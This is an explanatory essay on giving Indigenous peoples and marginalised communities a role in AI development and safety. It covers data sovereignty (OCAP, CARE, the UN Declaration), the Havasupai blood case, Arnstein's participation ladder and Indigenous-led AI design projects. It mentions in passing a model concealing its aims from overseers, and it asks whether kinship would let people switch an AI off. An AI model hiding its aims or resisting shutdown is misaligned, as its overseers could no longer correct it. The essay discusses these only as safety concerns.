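# Including Indigenous Knowledge Systems and Marginalised Communities in AI Safety Research and Deployment

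## Who is to be included, and in what

In the debate over artificial intelligence (AI) safety, inclusion means giving people outside the companies and laboratories that build AI systems some part in how those systems are made, tested and used. The debate centres on the people most exposed to harm, including Indigenous peoples, such as the Māori of New Zealand and the Sámi of northern Europe, and other marginalised communities. These communities have little power over the institutions that affect them, for example because of race, caste, disability, language, gender or poverty. In 2025 the Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, a United Nations (UN) body, stressed the importance of including Indigenous peoples in the development, governance and application of AI, according to UN DESA's *Ensuring Indigenous Peoples’ rights in the age of AI*.

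In Australia, an AI tool that screens eyes for disease gave Aboriginal patients a high rate of false positives. *AI must be built with Indigenous Knowledges, not against them* (Vidanaarachchi, Perera and colleagues, 2026) traces the error to the training data, which came exclusively from clinics in China and included no Aboriginal patients. The tool probably did not account for natural variation in retinal pigmentation. Aboriginal people may well want the technology despite this error. Aboriginal medical clinics in Western Australia are trialling AI-assisted screening for diabetic retinopathy, a leading cause of preventable blindness, in areas where screening rates have long lagged.

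### Indigenous peoples and marginalised communities

No UN body has adopted an official definition of "indigenous". The UN factsheet *Who are indigenous peoples?* instead lists characteristics. The first is self-identification, which means that a person identifies as Indigenous and the community accepts them as a member. The rest describe peoples, who have continuity with societies that existed before colonists or settlers came, close ties to a territory, their own language and beliefs, and their own social, economic or political systems. *Are Indigenous Peoples Minorities?* (Nagy, 2026) summarises the slightly stricter definition in the International Labour Organization's Convention 169, a 1989 treaty. The Convention covers culturally distinct groups that keep at least some of their own institutions and either descend from a territory's inhabitants before conquest or colonisation or live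 in conditions that set them apart from the dominant society. An older working definition, which UN DESA (2004) reproduces, also mentions a people's own legal system.

An Indigenous knowledge system is a people's body of knowledge and its rules for testing that knowledge, passing it on and deciding who may hold it. It belongs to a place and a language and carries obligations. Vidanaarachchi and colleagues describe mātauranga Māori, the Māori knowledge system, as centred on the relationships between humans, non-humans and *te taiao*, the natural world. The rules about who may hold knowledge cause trouble for AI developers in particular. Obara (2026), in *Chadian environmental activist Hindou Oumarou*, observes that communities often hold such knowledge collectively, while conventional data protection covers individuals. A developer could therefore follow every privacy rule and get signed consent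 from everyone it records, yet still take knowledge that no individual was entitled to give.

Indigenous peoples have much in common with other marginalised communities, including poverty, discrimination, poor access to social services and a lack of political representation, according to the UN factsheet. The main argument for treating them as a distinct group comes from Daes and Eide (2000), in *Working paper on the relationship and distinction between the rights of persons*, which predates the 2007 UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples but draws on its draft. Asbjørn Eide, who wrote the first half, notes that minority rights belong to individual persons and are meant to secure effective participation in the larger society. The rights of Indigenous peoples belong mostly to the peoples as such, have land and natural resources at their core, and are meant to allocate authority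 so that these peoples can make their own decisions. Participation in the larger society then becomes optional, because a people with full authority over a matter does not need to take part in anyone else's decisions about it.

Erica-Irene Daes points out that a group defined by its weak position would lose its legal status once it gained equality. A Māori tribe that grew rich and influential might no longer be a marginalised community, but it would still be an Indigenous people with the same claims as before.

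In practice, the distinction between minorities and Indigenous peoples is less clear. Nagy reports that Indigenous peoples figure in the overwhelming majority of cases that the UN Human Rights Committee has decided on the merits under its article protecting minorities. Many of them reject the label "minority", but they use this article because the committee does not hear individual complaints under the article on self-determination. Eide himself doubted that the distinction was of much use in Asia and Africa.

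In AI, the distinction between including individuals and including a people's institutions has practical consequences. A developer that hires a hundred Māori adults to judge a chatbot's answers has included a hundred individuals, but no Māori institution has made any decision. The distinction also affects how evidence should be read. Much of it concerns general publics or marginalised groups that are not Indigenous, and a finding about American survey respondents cannot be assumed to apply to a people with its own institutions.

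### Two meanings of safety

AI safety in the narrow sense means preventing catastrophic misuse, such as using AI to help build a biological weapon, and loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways its operators can no longer correct. In the broad sense, it means preventing any serious harm from AI systems. The Australian eye-screening tool was unsafe only in the broad sense.

A fair part of the dispute over inclusion comes from people using "safety" in both a broad and a narrow sense. The claim that inclusion makes AI safer can be nearly self-evident in the broad sense and quite speculative in the narrow one. In the broad sense, the case for consulting Aboriginal patients and their clinics about a medical AI tool is simple, since they see its mistakes at first hand and its makers may not. In the narrow sense, advocates have to explain how inclusion would help. Language is one possibility,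 because a safeguard tested mainly in English may fail in a language that none of the developer's staff speak, and speakers of that language are well placed to notice. It is much less obvious what community knowledge would add to detecting, say, a model that conceals its aims from its overseers.

Some Indigenous critics think even the usual broad list of AI harms is incomplete. Hindou Oumarou Ibrahim, president of the Association for Indigenous Women and Peoples of Chad, told Obara that AI governance rests on a western, human-centred understanding of risk. She said policymakers are right to worry about misinformation, employment, discrimination and security, but pay far less attention to the natural world. If damage to a river is a serious harm from AI, then where to build a data centre is a safety question.

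### Where outsiders could enter

Participation here means any arrangement that lets people outside the organisation developing an AI system influence it, from answering a survey to holding a veto. The opportunities for participation are easiest to see in the development and use of a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots.

Inclusion begins with the training text. The developer gathers an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the model's internal numbers until the model predicts well how a passage continues. A language with little good text gives the model little to learn from. Greenlandic has roughly 60,000 speakers, but according to Meta-Wiki's *Closure of Greenlandic Wikipedia*, only one or two Greenlandic users contributed to its Wikipedia over two decades, and machine translators and later AI tools frequently filled it with nonsense. *A Shocking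 Amount of the Web is Machine Translated* (2024) notes that developers typically repeat Wikipedia articles several times in training text because they regard them as high in quality. Bad Greenlandic from one generation of software could therefore get extra weight in training the next.

Outsiders can get involved at this point by supplying or correcting text, licensing it with conditions, or refusing to hand it over. Most people whose writing is already in the training text never knew they were contributing. In *Power to the People?*, Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) discuss whether such "passive" involvement is participation, and conclude that people must know they are taking part for it to count.

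A model fresh from this stage continues text, but it does not reliably answer a question or decline to help with a crime. Developers shape its conduct in further training. In preference training, people called raters see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, and their picks are the preference data. The developer then commonly fits a second model, the reward model, which gives every answer a score r such that the probability of a rater's preferring answer A to answer B is

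P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)).

Further training then moves the language model towards answers with high scores. If nine raters in ten prefer A, and the tenth, who belongs to a minority, prefers B for a reason the others do not know, the formula's best fit is r_A − r_B = ln 9, or about 2.2. Answer A gets the higher score, and the minority's judgement only makes the gap smaller than it would have been if every rater had preferred A.

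Constitutional training replaces many of the human picks with a model's picks, guided by a constitution, which is a written list of principles. The model first criticises and rewrites its own answers using a principle. A model then picks which of two answers fits the principles better, and these picks serve as preference data. Developers can combine the two methods. Outsiders can take part by rating answers, writing the guidelines that raters follow, or writing the constitution.

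Evaluation and red teaming come next. Evaluation means running the model through set tests, and red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail so that the developer can find and fix the failure. Outsiders can do the red teaming. They can also help decide what counts as a failure, which probably gives them more influence, because tests cover only the failures that someone thought to include.

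At release, the developer decides whether to offer the model, to whom and with what limits. An outside body could advise on that decision or have the right to block it. Once the model is in operation, firms build products on it, users complain, and data centres draw power and water. Grist's *Data centers are booming. Indigenous leaders want help protecting their lands* reports that Maren Storslett, a member of the Sámi Parliament in Norway, told a UN meeting that large data centres already put immense pressure on Sámi territory. Some Indigenous peoples welcome such projects for the economic benefits. Indigenous leaders want data centre developers to obtain free, prior and informed consent, which means that a people agrees through its own institutions, without pressure, before a project starts and with full information.

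### Arnstein's ladder

How much power an outsider has at any of these points varies widely. The usual scale for it comes from Arnstein (1969), *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, which studied US federal programmes for poor neighbourhoods and ranked arrangements by how far they let citizens determine the result. The article reproduces a French student poster that conjugates the verb "participate", with "they profit" in place of "they participate".

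Arnstein's ladder has eight rungs. On the lowest two, manipulation (1) and therapy (2), officials try to win people over or cure them, which Arnstein refused to call participation. Informing (3) and consultation (4) let people hear and be heard. Placation (5) lets them advise, but powerholders keep the right to decide. Citizens begin to gain power at partnership (6), where they negotiate and share decisions. Under delegated power (7) they have the dominant say over a particular plan, and under citizen control (8) they run the programme.

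A survey belongs on the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder. Arnstein objected that surveys give respondents no power, and she also distrusted the answers. Repeated surveys found that poor mothers most wanted small playgrounds, but most of the women had answered without knowing their options. They might have ranked playgrounds lower had they known that free health insurance was possible. A survey about how a chatbot should behave has the same weakness if nobody tells respondents what else the developer could do.

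Paid rating is harder to place on Arnstein's ladder, because she thought that hiring people could occur on any rung and for good or bad motives. More than 49,000 paid workers in 167 countries checked the images in ImageNet, a collection of roughly 14 million, according to Birhane and colleagues, who add that publications often leave such contributors out. A rater who applies the developer's guidelines resembles a paid survey respondent, and so belongs on rung four at best. A community organisation that wrote the guidelines and could withdraw its raters would stand much higher.

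An advisory board is on the first rung if it exists to lend its name, and on the fifth if the developer hears its advice but may ignore it. A veto belongs on the sixth or seventh. In Philadelphia, a residents' council won five of the eleven seats on the policy committee and more than $20,000 a month, part of which paid for its own planners and organisers. No plan could go to the city council until the residents had reviewed it and the two sides had settled their differences. Federal law still left the final veto with the city council, so anyone assessing a community veto over an AI system should ask who can override it.

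Arnstein called the ladder a simplification and thought that the real world might have 150 rungs. It also fits marginalised communities better than it fits Indigenous peoples. Her list of "have-nots" puts Native Americans with Black, Puerto Rican and poor white citizens, whereas Daes and Eide later distinguished Indigenous peoples from other marginalised groups. Most of the rungs measure how much power people have in a programme that someone else has set up, but a people that claims authority over its own knowledge wants to decide whether there should be a programme at all.

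### What inclusion is supposed to achieve

A technical outcome is a measurable change in a model's behaviour, a test or a safeguard. People also argue for inclusion on grounds of fair process, because those who bear the consequences of a decision should have a say in it, and of rights, because some decisions are not the developer's to make alone. A project can achieve one of these aims without the others. Fewer false positives among Aboriginal patients would be a technical outcome, and the maker of the eye-screening tool might achieve it by buying suitable retinal images without consulting any Aboriginal organisation. Or patients and their clinics might govern a project from start to finish and end up with a tool that is no more accurate.

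Large American companies pursued the technical aim by itself in the 1970s and 1980s, when they adopted participatory design to make better office technology at lower cost. According to Birhane and colleagues, the method did not need to benefit participants and was very unlikely to empower them.

The aim of inclusion also determines which evidence is relevant. If a study found that inclusion did not change error rates, it would weaken the case for inclusion as a way for safety teams to find failures. It would have little bearing on the argument that communities have a right to consent, because that argument does not depend on accuracy.

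One view is that Indigenous peoples have authority over AI that affects them, their lands or their knowledge, regardless of how this affects a model's performance. Another is that Indigenous knowledge can change how people think about and build AI. Advocates of wider participation, who mostly mean participation by the general public and marginalised communities, argue that it makes AI safer and its rules more legitimate. Sceptics argue that inclusion changes little, either because developers keep the decisions that matter or because the most serious risks need other remedies.

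## The view that Indigenous peoples hold authority over AI that touches them

People who hold that Indigenous peoples have authority over AI care less about how many outsiders a developer listens to than about who has the right to decide. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Indigenous peoples have a right to self-determination, so they govern their own affairs.
2. A people's knowledge and language, and data about the people, belong to it collectively.
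3. AI developers use this knowledge, language and data.
4. Anyone who wants to use what belongs to a people needs its consent, which it may refuse.

AI developers therefore need the consent of the peoples whose knowledge, language and data they use, whether or not that consent makes AI safer.

Developers almost certainly use such material, since a chatbot that can write Māori must have learned from Māori text. In Te Ao Māori News' *Rangatahi voices at the forefront of Aotearoa’s first Indigenous Tech Summit* (2026), Sakura Kawakami Potaka-Dewes, who wrote a book on Indigenous AI governance, says the biggest risk she identified is companies such as OpenAI taking Māori data.

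Collective ownership is harder to defend. The First Nations Information Governance Centre, in *The First Nations Principles of OCAP®*, acknowledges that no Western law or concept recognises a community's rights in its information. That may be overstated, since a company can own a trade secret that none of its employees may give away. But much of what developers collect is already public, sometimes because an outsider published it, and trade secret law does not protect public information.

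Some people who hold this view avoid talking about ownership. Amber Craig, a Māori technologist, treats data as a *taonga*, or treasure, which people steward rather than own, according to Te Ao Māori News' *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* (2026). She compares collecting the data to surveying, mapping and taking Māori land, and expects companies to sell it back to Māori as a service that tells them about their own knowledge and ancestry. If she is right, the case for Indigenous authority depends only on control of the data, because a steward can refuse a request as firmly as an owner can.

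The argument also leaves out AI that developers build without a people's material, such as the Australian eye-screening tool, which contained no data from Aboriginal patients. Authority over that tool would have to rest on a people's right to decide matters that affect them.

For a related reason, holders of the view object to calling Indigenous peoples "stakeholders". A stakeholder has an interest that the decision-maker weighs against others. On this view, Indigenous peoples have the authority to decide, as a homeowner does over the sale of her house. *The CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) calls Indigenous peoples and their nations "rightsholders" and uses "stakeholder" for Indigenous groups without inherent sovereignty, such as health organisations, non-profits and businesses. An AI company that consults an Aboriginal health charity may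 therefore still lack the consent of any Indigenous nation.

### The UN Declaration

The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) recognises their right to self-determination (Article 3). Four other articles matter most for AI.

Under Article 18, Indigenous peoples have the right to take part in decisions that would affect their rights, through representatives they choose by their own procedures. An Indigenous adviser picked by a company would not meet that standard. Under Article 19, states must consult a people's representative institutions in good faith "in order to obtain" its free, prior and informed consent before they adopt laws or administrative measures that may affect it, such as a rule that lets software decide welfare claims.

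Article 31 covers a people's right to maintain, control, protect and develop its cultural heritage, its traditional knowledge and the intellectual property in both. This heritage and knowledge include oral traditions, literatures, medicines and genetic resources. Article 32 extends the duty to seek consent so that it also covers projects affecting a people's lands or resources, which would include a data centre.

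Carroll and colleagues read the Declaration, and Article 31 especially, as support for Indigenous control over Indigenous data, although none of the four articles contains the word "data". Article 11 may be more useful for text that developers have already collected. It obliges states to provide redress, which may include restitution, for cultural and intellectual property taken without a people's consent.

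The UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples is a General Assembly resolution and does not bind states as a treaty would. More than 140 states voted for it. Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States voted against it but later endorsed it. Its duties fall mainly on states, so an AI company that ignores it breaks the law only if a state has written the relevant right into its legislation. Article 38 calls for such legislation where appropriate.

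The wording on consent in the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples is weaker than many summaries suggest. Articles 10 and 29 rule out relocating a people, or storing hazardous materials on its land, without its consent. Articles 19 and 32 require states to consult in order to obtain consent, and readers can reasonably disagree about what follows if a state consults in good faith and the people still refuses. A veto over AI therefore needs support from the argument about ownership or stewardship, because someone who sincerely seeks an owner's permission and doesn't get it still may not take what is owned.

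### OCAP and CARE

In 1998 the steering committee of a health survey of First Nations and Inuit in Canada turned collective control into four working principles: ownership, control, access and possession (OCAP). The First Nations Information Governance Centre, which looks after OCAP, defines them as follows. Ownership means that a community owns its information collectively, as an individual owns personal information. Control means that First Nations may seek control over every stage of research and information management that affects them, from planning onwards. Access means that they must be able to get information about themselves wherever it is held and decide who else may see it. Possession means physical control of the data.

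The committee started with "OCA" and soon added the "P", for possession. Possession matters in practice because a university that has a First Nation's health records on its server can send a copy to an AI company, even though the First Nation may own the records in principle.

Each First Nation may interpret OCAP in its own way, and some have passed privacy laws, set up committees to review research or signed data-sharing agreements. The Centre insists that the principles belong specifically to First Nations, not to Indigenous peoples in general. It registered OCAP as a trademark after finding that researchers and others had misrepresented it.

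Indigenous and allied researchers drafted a global equivalent, the CARE principles, in Gaborone, Botswana, in November 2018 and released them in 2019. CARE responds to the FAIR principles, under which scientific data should be findable, accessible, interoperable (able to work with other data and software) and reusable. If an archive puts recordings of an Indigenous people's songs online with a good catalogue, standard file formats and a licence that allows reuse, it follows FAIR closely and also makes the songs easy for an AI developer to use. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, in *CARE Principles for Indigenous Data Governance*, objects that such principles make sharing easier while ignoring differences in power and the history behind the data.

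Carroll and colleagues set out what the four CARE principles require. Collective benefit means that Indigenous peoples should be able to use the data themselves, for instance to make policy or judge services. Authority to control means that they determine the rules for governing their data. Responsibility means that anyone who works with the data should build respectful relationships with the people it came from and help them develop their own data skills. Ethics means that Indigenous peoples' rights and wellbeing come first throughout the life of the data, and that they themselves assess its benefits, harms and future uses.

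The drafters meant CARE to work alongside FAIR. In the archive, the songs could stay in the catalogue while the people they belong to decide who may listen to or copy them. But CARE is less demanding than OCAP. It has no principle of possession, and where another institution holds the data, its principle of authority requires only that Indigenous peoples be "actively involved" in decisions about it. Carroll and colleagues note that non-Indigenous institutions hold most Indigenous data.

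### The Havasupai case

The standard example of a collective harm that individual consent does not prevent comes from genetics. In 1989 members of the Havasupai Tribe, who live in the Grand Canyon, asked John Martin, an anthropologist at Arizona State University, why diabetes was increasing among them. The tribal council authorised research into a genetic link in May 1990, according to *Indigenous Peoples’ human genomic sovereignty*. By 1994 researchers had taken blood from about 400 members, according to *Developing Successful Collaborative Research Partnerships with AI/AN Communities* (AI/AN means American Indian and Alaska Native), though the first paper gives a lower number.

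The consent form allowed research into "the causes of behavioral/medical disorders", but the members believed they were giving blood only for diabetes research. Accounts differ on whether they all signed. The researchers did not find the genetic link. They and others also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's migration. The tribe found out in 2003, when a member, Carletta Tilousi, attended a dissertation presentation.

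The tribe sued in 2004. A trial court dismissed the claims because the plaintiffs had not followed Arizona's rules on giving notice of a claim. In 2008 the state's Court of Appeals read those rules more leniently, as AZAPP Blog's *Havasupai Tribe v. Ariz. Board of Regents* (2008) explains. The sides settled in April 2010, so the case left open whether researchers legally need a tribe's consent. Under the settlement, the tribe received compensation and the return of its samples.

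Better individual consent would have solved only part of the problem. Members who had known about the schizophrenia research could have refused to take part. But even if a hundred members had fully understood the migration study and agreed to it, the published finding would also have been about those who refused. Hank Greely, interviewed in *The Ethics of Our Inquiry*, points out that the Havasupai knew that their ancestors had been created in the canyon, while the researchers used their DNA to support an account of origins in Asia. Findings on inbreeding or mental illness would likewise have described every member.

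Removing the donors' names would not have solved this problem. *Secondary uses and the governance of de-identified data* notes that US rules on human research exempt samples that researchers cannot link to a person, even though a group can still be harmed if its name stays with the samples. Ordinary ethics review did not solve it either. The university's review board had approved research on both diabetes and schizophrenia, according to *Designing Inclusive HPV Cancer Vaccines and Increasing Uptake among Native Americans*. A tribal council with authority over the samples could have approved the diabetes research and refused the rest.

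The First Nations Information Governance Centre lists the Havasupai study among the motives for creating OCAP. That cannot be quite right, because Tilousi discovered the misuse five years after OCAP began. The case has since become the usual reference point, and similar gaps remain. *Seeking consent for research with indigenous communities* assessed 38 guidelines and found that many included commitments to protect the community without specifying how. Some recommended broad consent for "future research", which could easily include training an AI model nobody had thought of at the time.

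### The case for authority over AI in 2025 and 2026

Krystal Tsosie, a Navajo geneticist at Arizona State University, spoke about AI at a 2026 meeting in Montreal. She said that companies use Indigenous communities' data to develop health technology that those communities often cannot get or afford, according to BetaKit's *How Indigenous technologists are building data sovereignty into AI*. She wants communities to set the research questions and to house samples and data on their ancestral lands. In Australia, more than forty Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander researchers, practitioners, community members and allies met in January 2025 to discuss the future of AI. They called for a coalition to ensure that the technology empowers Indigenous people and does not exploit them, according to *Report calls for AI road map* (Ham, 2025).

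Miole and Park (2026), writing in the United Nations magazine *UN Chronicle*, want AI policy to treat Indigenous data sovereignty, a people's right to govern data about itself, as a legal and ethical requirement. They call for Indigenous-led rules for sorting data by group, including rules on who can refuse. They want consent to cover a system's whole life, from design to later revisions. They also want Indigenous people to sit on the bodies that set standards, audit systems and review risks, instead of serving as "consultees", and they want some knowledge kept out of digital form. Miole and Park work at the United Nations University, but the article gives their own views.

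Consent over a system's whole life is the most demanding item on the list. Developers revise large models often, and Miole and Park do not explain how a people could withdraw consent once a model has been trained on that people's data. They also want communities to help govern "any system" that uses their languages. A general chatbot may contain scraps of text from hundreds of peoples. If each of them could block the whole model, no developer could release one. The demand is more workable if a people's refusal covers only its own material, which the developer would then have to leave out.

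For their project *Relational Futures*, Carlson and Worrell (2026) surveyed 36 people online and spoke to 22 in yarning circles, an Aboriginal form of group conversation. Their paper, *No accountability, no checks and balances, no responsibility*, reports that the Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander participants had limited trust in AI and that many were willing to refuse it, though they did not reject technology outright. The researchers showed participants a picture of an "AI Elder", a system that might advise people on culture. Participants wanted to know who it would speak for and answer to. Elders have authority because of their relationships and responsibilities, which a chatbot with the same information would lack.

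The project's report, Macquarie University's *Relational Futures* (2026), recommends formal decision-making roles for Indigenous people and community control of data in all AI systems. Its initial findings come from a few dozen people, so they cannot show what Indigenous Australians in general think. They also would not count as consent by this view's own standard, because the participants spoke as individuals and not for any Indigenous people's institutions.

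### Who may speak for a people

A developer that accepts the whole argument still has to know whom to ask. Potaka-Dewes points out that every *iwi*, or tribe, has its own variety of Māori, and that large AI companies reduce these to one. An iwi could consent to the use of recordings in its own dialect, but it is not obvious who could consent for the Māori language as a whole. Craig bases her work on a strategy for the *hapū*, a smaller group within an iwi. The Sámi live in Norway, Sweden, Finland and Russia, so a Sámi body in one country cannot easily speak for Sámi in the others.

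The usual reply is that each people must settle this question for itself. Under Article 33 of the Declaration, Indigenous peoples determine the structure and membership of their own institutions, and Article 36 protects their right to cooperate across borders. Some already have larger bodies, such as the Iwi Chairs' Forum in New Zealand, which Carroll and colleagues mention. Internal disagreement does not cancel a people's authority, just as a government that won 51 per cent of the vote can still sign a treaty.

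This reply deals with the claim that a divided people has no authority, but it is little help to a developer when two bodies claim to speak for the same people. The developer will be tempted to pick the more agreeable one. The developer could avoid some of these disputes by asking the smallest body that holds the material. Where nobody can give valid consent, the view implies that the developer should not use the material, which will sometimes frustrate people who wanted to share it.

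### Members who want the technology

Many Indigenous people want AI, and some are building it. Shani Gwin, a Métis entrepreneur, worked with elders and community members on a tool that detects racism and misinformation about Indigenous peoples, according to CityNews' *Create change* (2026). Vaughan and Francis Woolagoodja, a Dambimangari Traditional Owner, make the case for AI in Aboriginal communities in *How AI has powerful uses for First Nations oral cultural knowledge* (2026). One of Carlson and Worrell's participants was most worried about being left behind. A collective veto could leave such people worse off for a principle they do not share.

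The Navajo Nation placed a moratorium on genetic research before the Havasupai learned what had happened to their blood. *Perspectives on Genetic Research*, a survey of Navajo community members, notes that research on how genes affect people's response to medicines may now offer benefits. Under the moratorium, a Navajo patient who would gladly take part misses out on those possible benefits, as do the people who support it.

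Defenders of the veto can reply that every government restricts some people who disagree with it. A city's ban on facial recognition also applies to residents who would like more cameras. They can add that most Indigenous advocates of AI want control over it and would use a veto selectively. Gwin's tool, for example, will not give away traditional teachings. The Declaration also limits what a people may do to its members by protecting the human rights of individuals, and Article 24 gives them access to all health services without discrimination.

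A people's authority therefore looks strongest over what its members hold in common and weakest over what a member does alone. The people could refuse to let a developer train AI on its clinic's records, but it would have a poor case for stopping a member from having an AI-assisted eye test. The hard cases fall in between. A woman's recording of her grandmother's stories belongs to her family but may contain knowledge that only the people as a whole can release. Her genome is her own, but it reveals something about her relatives and her people.

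### Groups without governing institutions

Other marginalised groups can be harmed in the way the Havasupai were. If a company trained a model on data from a few hundred deaf volunteers and announced that deaf people were prone to some mental illness, the stigma would affect deaf people who had never heard of the project. Carroll and colleagues suggest that CARE could guide the handling of data about minorities and other collectives.

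The claim to authority is harder to extend to other marginalised groups, because it rests on self-determination and on institutions that can give or refuse consent. A deaf association can withhold recordings it made and bargain for its members, but it has no authority over deaf people who never joined. Indigenous advocates also have a reason to keep their claim separate. If every group with an interest in AI could claim a veto, developers would have to weigh the vetoes against each other, and Indigenous peoples would again be treated as one stakeholder among many.

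Groups without such institutions can still argue for consultation and for laws that protect everyone's data. In *Data is the new bison*, Appel quotes Mick Elliott of Okanese First Nation in Canada, who wants legal limits on data collection like those in Europe. He argues that the current way of doing business harms both Indigenous and non-Indigenous people.

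## The view that Indigenous knowledge can change how AI is conceived and built

Indigenous peoples could control all their own data without changing how AI is designed. Some scholars, many of them Indigenous, want to change the design too. They argue that AI research rests on one idea of intelligence, in which a single agent, separate from the world, pursues its goals as efficiently as it can. Indigenous knowledge systems contain other ideas of intelligence, and these scholars think people could use them to build different kinds of AI.

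Lewis, Whaanga and Yolgörmez (2024), in *Abundant intelligences*, direct much of their criticism at a definition that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published in 2007. Legg and Hutter wrote that intelligence measures "an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula gives an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ).

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes μ, so simple environments count for more.

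Lewis and colleagues like that this definition ties intelligence to an environment, but they object that it still assigns the score to one self-contained agent and neglects the web of relations that any agent enters. A defender could answer that relatives, neighbours and rivers can all be part of μ. But the formula doesn't determine what deserves a reward, and communities disagree about that. A farming tool that raises yields while wearing out the soil counts as highly intelligent if the reward is this year's yield.

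Similar assumptions appear in ordinary software. Lewis and colleagues list several, including that the user is an individual, that she puts her own wellbeing first, and that text can be separated from its context. A health chatbot that asks a patient only what she wants for herself reflects the first two assumptions, and may serve her badly if her family makes such decisions together.

Their historical argument is weaker. Legg and Hutter quote the psychologist Linda Gottfredson's definition of intelligence from a 1994 newspaper statement that also ranked racial groups by average IQ. But they also drew on many other definitions, and the statement's claims about race don't make their formula wrong. The history does help explain why peoples whom IQ testers once ranked low might distrust a new scale of intelligence.

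### From kinship to working systems

The best-known early statement of the view is *Making Kin with the Machines* (2018), an essay by Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite. They consider how AI might fit into people's relationships with each other and with non-human beings. Sapignoli and Hudson (2026) summarise its three perspectives in *Indigenous-led futures in Artificial Intelligence*. Arista begins with the Hawaiian concept of *ʻāina*, or land, and wants AI to be part of a network of mutual care. Pechawis, who is Plains Cree, questions the division between animate and inanimate things and suggests that an AI could be kin. Kite, who draws on Lakota thought, traces AI to the minerals in its hardware and concludes that a good relationship with a machine requires a good relationship with the land it came from.

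The essay proposes an attitude towards machines but did not produce a machine. It also fits awkwardly with safety in the narrow sense. Sapignoli and Hudson describe the goal as "non-dominating relations" between humans and artificial agents, whereas people who worry about loss of control want to be able to correct an AI or switch it off whether or not it agrees. The two aims may be compatible, since relatives often restrain each other, as when a family takes away a grandfather's car keys. But nobody seems to have worked out when kinship would permit people to switch an AI off.

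Thinking in terms of relationships does not settle whether an AI can be a relative. Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk also start from the idea that people exist through their relations with others, but they conclude in *Robot Rights?* (2020) that robots are not the kind of beings that could have rights.

In 2019 representatives of fourteen communities, including Māori, Lakota, Anishinaabe and Native Hawaiians, met in Honolulu to discuss what AI might have become if Indigenous thinkers had conceived it from the start. The result was the *Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Position Paper* (2020), which Lewis edited. A protocol here is a people's rules for proper conduct. The paper has seven guidelines:

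1. Design for a particular place and community.
2. Build relationships and give something back.
3. Be responsible and accountable to the community.
4. Develop rules for governing AI from Indigenous protocols.
5. Recognise that all computing technology is cultural.
6. Apply ethical design to the whole "stack", from the hardware upwards.
7. Respect data sovereignty.

The sixth would probably require the most work from a large developer, which would have to find out who mined the metals in its chips and what will happen to the chips after use. Kite's contribution to the paper models the making of a computing device on the building of a Lakota sweat lodge. The group also produced small prototypes, such as Hua Kiʻi, an app that gives the Hawaiian names of objects in photographs. Angie Abdilla, a Palawa scholar who took part, led a separate project that rewrote Aboriginal cultural protocols as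 rules in code.

Lewis and Hēmi Whaanga, a Māori scholar, then launched Abundant Intelligences, a six-year research programme. Its members come from 16 Indigenous communities and work in local groups called pods. In 2024 there were four pods. The one in Hawaii works on soil, and the one in New York State works on Lakota art and dream science. The Canadian pod is trying to bring Blackfoot and Haudenosaunee stories into the way AI systems represent the world. The New Zealand pod wants AI tools that reflect a Māori view of language, health and genealogy.

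Each pod is supposed to learn how a community understands its own knowledge, imagine a technology with its members, put the knowledge into machine-readable form, and then build, test and introduce the system. In 2024 Lewis and colleagues described nearly all the results in the future tense. They admitted that combining Indigenous knowledge with computing might be too difficult, or might not transform AI in the way they hoped. Two years later, Sapignoli and Hudson described a ten-day meeting of more than 60 people but no finished system. The main claim therefore remains untested, though the programme still has years to run.

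Tikanga in Technology, a project at the University of Waikato in New Zealand, ran from 2020 to 2025 and so offers firmer evidence. *Tikanga* are Māori customs and protocols. The project set out partly to explore new ways of making technology Māori, but its members ended up adapting existing AI. Te Taka Keegan, who had earlier led work on Google's Māori-language interface, thought an entirely Māori generative model would cost too much. He recommended adapting general models and giving them controlled access to collections of Māori knowledge. Maui Hudson, who led the project, and his co-author Maria Sapignoli write that indigenising technology came to mean asserting authority over as many parts of the AI chain as possible. That aim is worthwhile, but it belongs mostly to the previous view, since the model inside the system still works as it did before.

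Earth Friendly Computation, a proposal by the Hawaiian geneticist Keolu Fox and others, would change the infrastructure that AI models run on by building small, renewable-powered data centres on tribal lands. It draws on the *ahupuaʻa*, a Hawaiian system for managing land and water from the mountains to the sea, under which people take what they need only while the environment can sustain it. A data centre run this way would fit its computing to the local supply of water and power, whereas a commercial one usually looks for more supply when demand rises.

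Most research on Indigenous peoples and AI has had more modest aims. In their review *Indigenous peoples and artificial intelligence*, Perera, Vidanaarachchi and colleagues (2025) sorted 53 studies published from 2012 to January 2023 into four overlapping categories. Two concern AI that helps Indigenous peoples preserve knowledge or solve problems they have identified, and a third covers the dangers of AI. The fourth, the only one that bears directly on the view in this section, covers Indigenous knowledge as a way to improve AI itself.

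Vidanaarachchi and colleagues give examples from the review, such as a prototype app that recognises wildflowers and plays their Noongar names, and a project in California that maps plants important to the Amah Mutsun Tribal Band. Both apply familiar techniques to Indigenous purposes. According to Sapignoli and Hudson, Indigenous people led only six of the 53 studies. The review period ended about two months after the release of ChatGPT, so the review could include very little work on the systems that now dominate the field.

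### Four concepts and what advocates derive from them

**Kaitiakitanga** is usually translated as "guardianship". The Māori scholar and minister Māori Marsden, who wrote an influential account of it in 1992, broke the word into three parts. *Tiaki* means to guard, preserve, foster or watch over, *kai-* marks the person who does so, and *-tanga* forms an abstract noun. Marsden rejected "stewardship" as a translation because a steward looks after someone else's property. The definition in New Zealand's Resource Management Act 1991 did include stewardship, but otherwise described guardianship by the *tangata whenua* (the people of the land) of an area in accordance with tikanga. Kaitiakitanga therefore specifies who the guardians are and what rules they follow. The anthropologist Merata Kawharu likewise tied it to a group's authority over its territory.

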